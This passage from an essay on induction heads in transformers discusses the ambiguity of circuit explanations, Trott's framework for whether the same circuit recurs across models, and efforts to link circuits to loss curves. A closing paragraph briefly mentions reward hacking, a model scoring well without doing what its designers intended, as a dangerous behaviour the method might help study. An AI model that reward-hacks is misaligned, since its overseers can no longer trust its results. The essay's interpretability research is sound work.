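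These networks are far simpler than language models, and some of the ambiguity may come from having more neurons than the task needs. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations. Language models have far more to learn, which might reduce the number further. But ambiguity remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

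Induction heads have a milder version of the same problem. A high prefix-matching score is compatible with both the standard circuit and the positional one that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2. An experiment could distinguish them by changing only the positional information that the earlier head copies. This should make the positional circuit attend to the wrong place but should not affect the standard circuit, which matches previous tokens.

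A finer test has already changed one conclusion about induction. Arora and colleagues first used a test on Mamba that could detect only what passed between layers, so they missed that both steps of induction took place within a single layer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique underlying explanation. This is compatible with the results of Méloux and colleagues, since a network may compute something in only one way even if the available tests can't identify it. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic answer, that an explanation only needs to let people predict and control the model. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to stop a model from repeating text needs to know which heads to remove, and the behavioural score is a good guide. The score would not have been enough to design the smeared-key experiment, which required knowing what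 the keys contain.

### Does the same mechanism recur?

Olsson and colleagues explain why universality matters by quoting an earlier comparison with anatomy. If every animal species had an unrelated anatomy, dissecting one would reveal little about the others. Researchers would likewise have to start again with each new model if every network had its own circuits.

The behavioural definition makes induction heads easy to find in many models, since anyone can feed in repeated random tokens and score each attention head. It is less suited to showing that one mechanism recurs, because heads that behave alike may work differently. Similarly, a search for animals that fly would find both birds and insects but would not show that their wings have different structures.

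*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes dividing the question of whether two models have "the same" circuit into five questions. The last column of the table compares results from earlier studies with Trott's categories.

| Kind of correspondence | What has to match | Evidence on induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Heads in many transformers pass the random-token test |
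| Developmental | When it forms | After about 64 million tokens in some models, about 2 billion in others |
| Positional | Where it is | Last layer in small attention-only models, mostly the first half in 24- and 40-layer models |
| Relational | Which components it works with | A previous-token head in small models, possibly a different partner in GPT-2 |
| Configurational | Its place or shape in weight-space | A shared eigenvalue pattern in small attention-only models |

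Trott considers induction heads promising because he thinks they meet the first four criteria. They meet the first most clearly, but the positional match is doubtful, since even relative depth varies with the size and type of model. He also says that induction heads meet the relational criterion by definition, because they belong to induction circuits. But the 2022 definition is based only on behaviour, so experiments are needed to establish whether induction heads have the same partner in every model.

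His own test concerned heads that attend to the previous token, which form the other half of the standard circuit. He examined nine training runs, with different random seeds, of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. As the models read English stories, he measured each head's average attention to the preceding token:

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ α(i, i − 1), summed over i from 2 to n

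where n is the number of tokens in a sentence. The highest score in each model rose at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly the same way in every run. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier and reached a higher level. The location of the heads was much less regular. In the smallest model, for example, they appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

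This is good evidence that the random starting weights have little effect on when such heads form. It is weaker evidence about other models, because these all shared the same training data, batch size and context length. Induction heads in such models should also form at about the same time under the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. Trott deliberately chose this narrow comparison as the case where interpretability findings should generalize most easily. He also notes that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

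Mamba, a recurrent model, has no attention heads to compare with a transformer's, but it can carry out the same two steps. Comparing recurrent models with transformers therefore means comparing steps rather than components, and universality is more plausible for the steps. But even the steps may vary between models, if GPT-2 does use the positional circuit.

### A bridge to the loss curve?

Olsson and colleagues compared their result with statistical physics. Thermodynamics relates the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas without following its molecules. Scaling laws similarly relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power without describing its circuits. Statistical physics derived the large-scale laws of gases from the behaviour of their particles. The phase change appears in the loss curve and has an explanation in terms of circuits, and it was the first comparable connection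 in machine learning that the researchers knew of.

Few other findings about the inside of a language model connect as many different measurements as the induction head result. The same circuit could explain both the loss bump and the failure of one-layer models to fit the scaling laws. Olsson and colleagues also expected the phase change to correspond to some very large feature of the loss landscape. Hoogland and colleagues later found that their estimate of the landscape's shape marked out a stage in which induction heads formed.

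But statistical physics identifies the particles responsible for a gas's pressure and also calculates that pressure from their number, mass and speed. A comparable result for language models would use how often text repeats itself and how strongly the heads copy to calculate the height of the bump, or to explain why the token-loss difference settles near 0.4 nats. The 2022 paper contains no such calculation.

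Before the phase change, loss falls more slowly in small models than in large ones, measured against the logarithm of the amount of training text. Afterwards it falls faster in the small ones. The circuit also does not explain why the order reverses at that point.

The later quantitative work has not closed this gap, because Muşat and colleagues' waiting times and Aoyama and colleagues' formula concern when the circuit forms, not how much it lowers a language model's loss.

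Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science". They hope for a mathematical theory of training that makes precise predictions from first principles and relates to interpretability as physics does to biology. In their view, interpretability gives theorists well-defined phenomena to explain. Theorists have often worked with highly simplified data, while interpretability researchers closely study how the structure of the data shapes what a model learns. Simon and colleagues list induction heads among the observations that have already stimulated such theory, and cite Reddy's work among the results.

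This contribution does not depend on the broad claim of 2022. Reddy's equations would be just as interesting if induction heads accounted for only a small part of what large models do with their context.

Theory can in turn help interpretability researchers by examining assumptions they take for granted. One that Simon and colleagues mention is locality, the idea that a function belongs to a particular subset of components. Induction heads only partly support this, since the network Singh and colleagues studied had several that could do the same job. A theory of training might explain when a network concentrates a function in a few heads rather than spreading it over many.

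The sceptical view is that induction heads are an unusually favourable case. Trott gives two reasons why they are good candidates for generalization, and both also make them unrepresentative. They work on the tokens themselves rather than on a human concept, and they directly help the model predict the next token, which is what it is trained to do. The pattern they complete is also common enough in text that learning it affects the average loss, whereas learning arithmetic would barely change the loss. Success with induction heads is therefore weak evidence of how often researchers will be able to explain a model's other abilities in the same way.

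Later evidence also weakened the case as a model for the field. The link between induction heads and in-context learning would have mattered most if these heads accounted for most in-context learning in large models, but Yin and Steinhardt found that function vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy as models grew. The link between induction heads and the token-loss difference held up much better, but that measure leaves out much of what people want from a large model.

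The sceptics are right about scale, but the narrower finding still has value. Interventions that could have refuted the account of literal copying did not, and the account still explains a visible event in training. The comparison with statistical physics is best read as an aim, because researchers have so far identified the components responsible but have not calculated their effect on the loss curve.

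Olsson and colleagues also hoped that studying one phase change closely would teach them about others, including the sudden appearance of dangerous behaviour. Their example was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended. The circuit is unlikely to help much with that, but the method of combining training snapshots with interventions on individual heads may. Dahiya and Blondin used a similar method to explain a temporary error that nobody could have found by looking for a bump in the loss.
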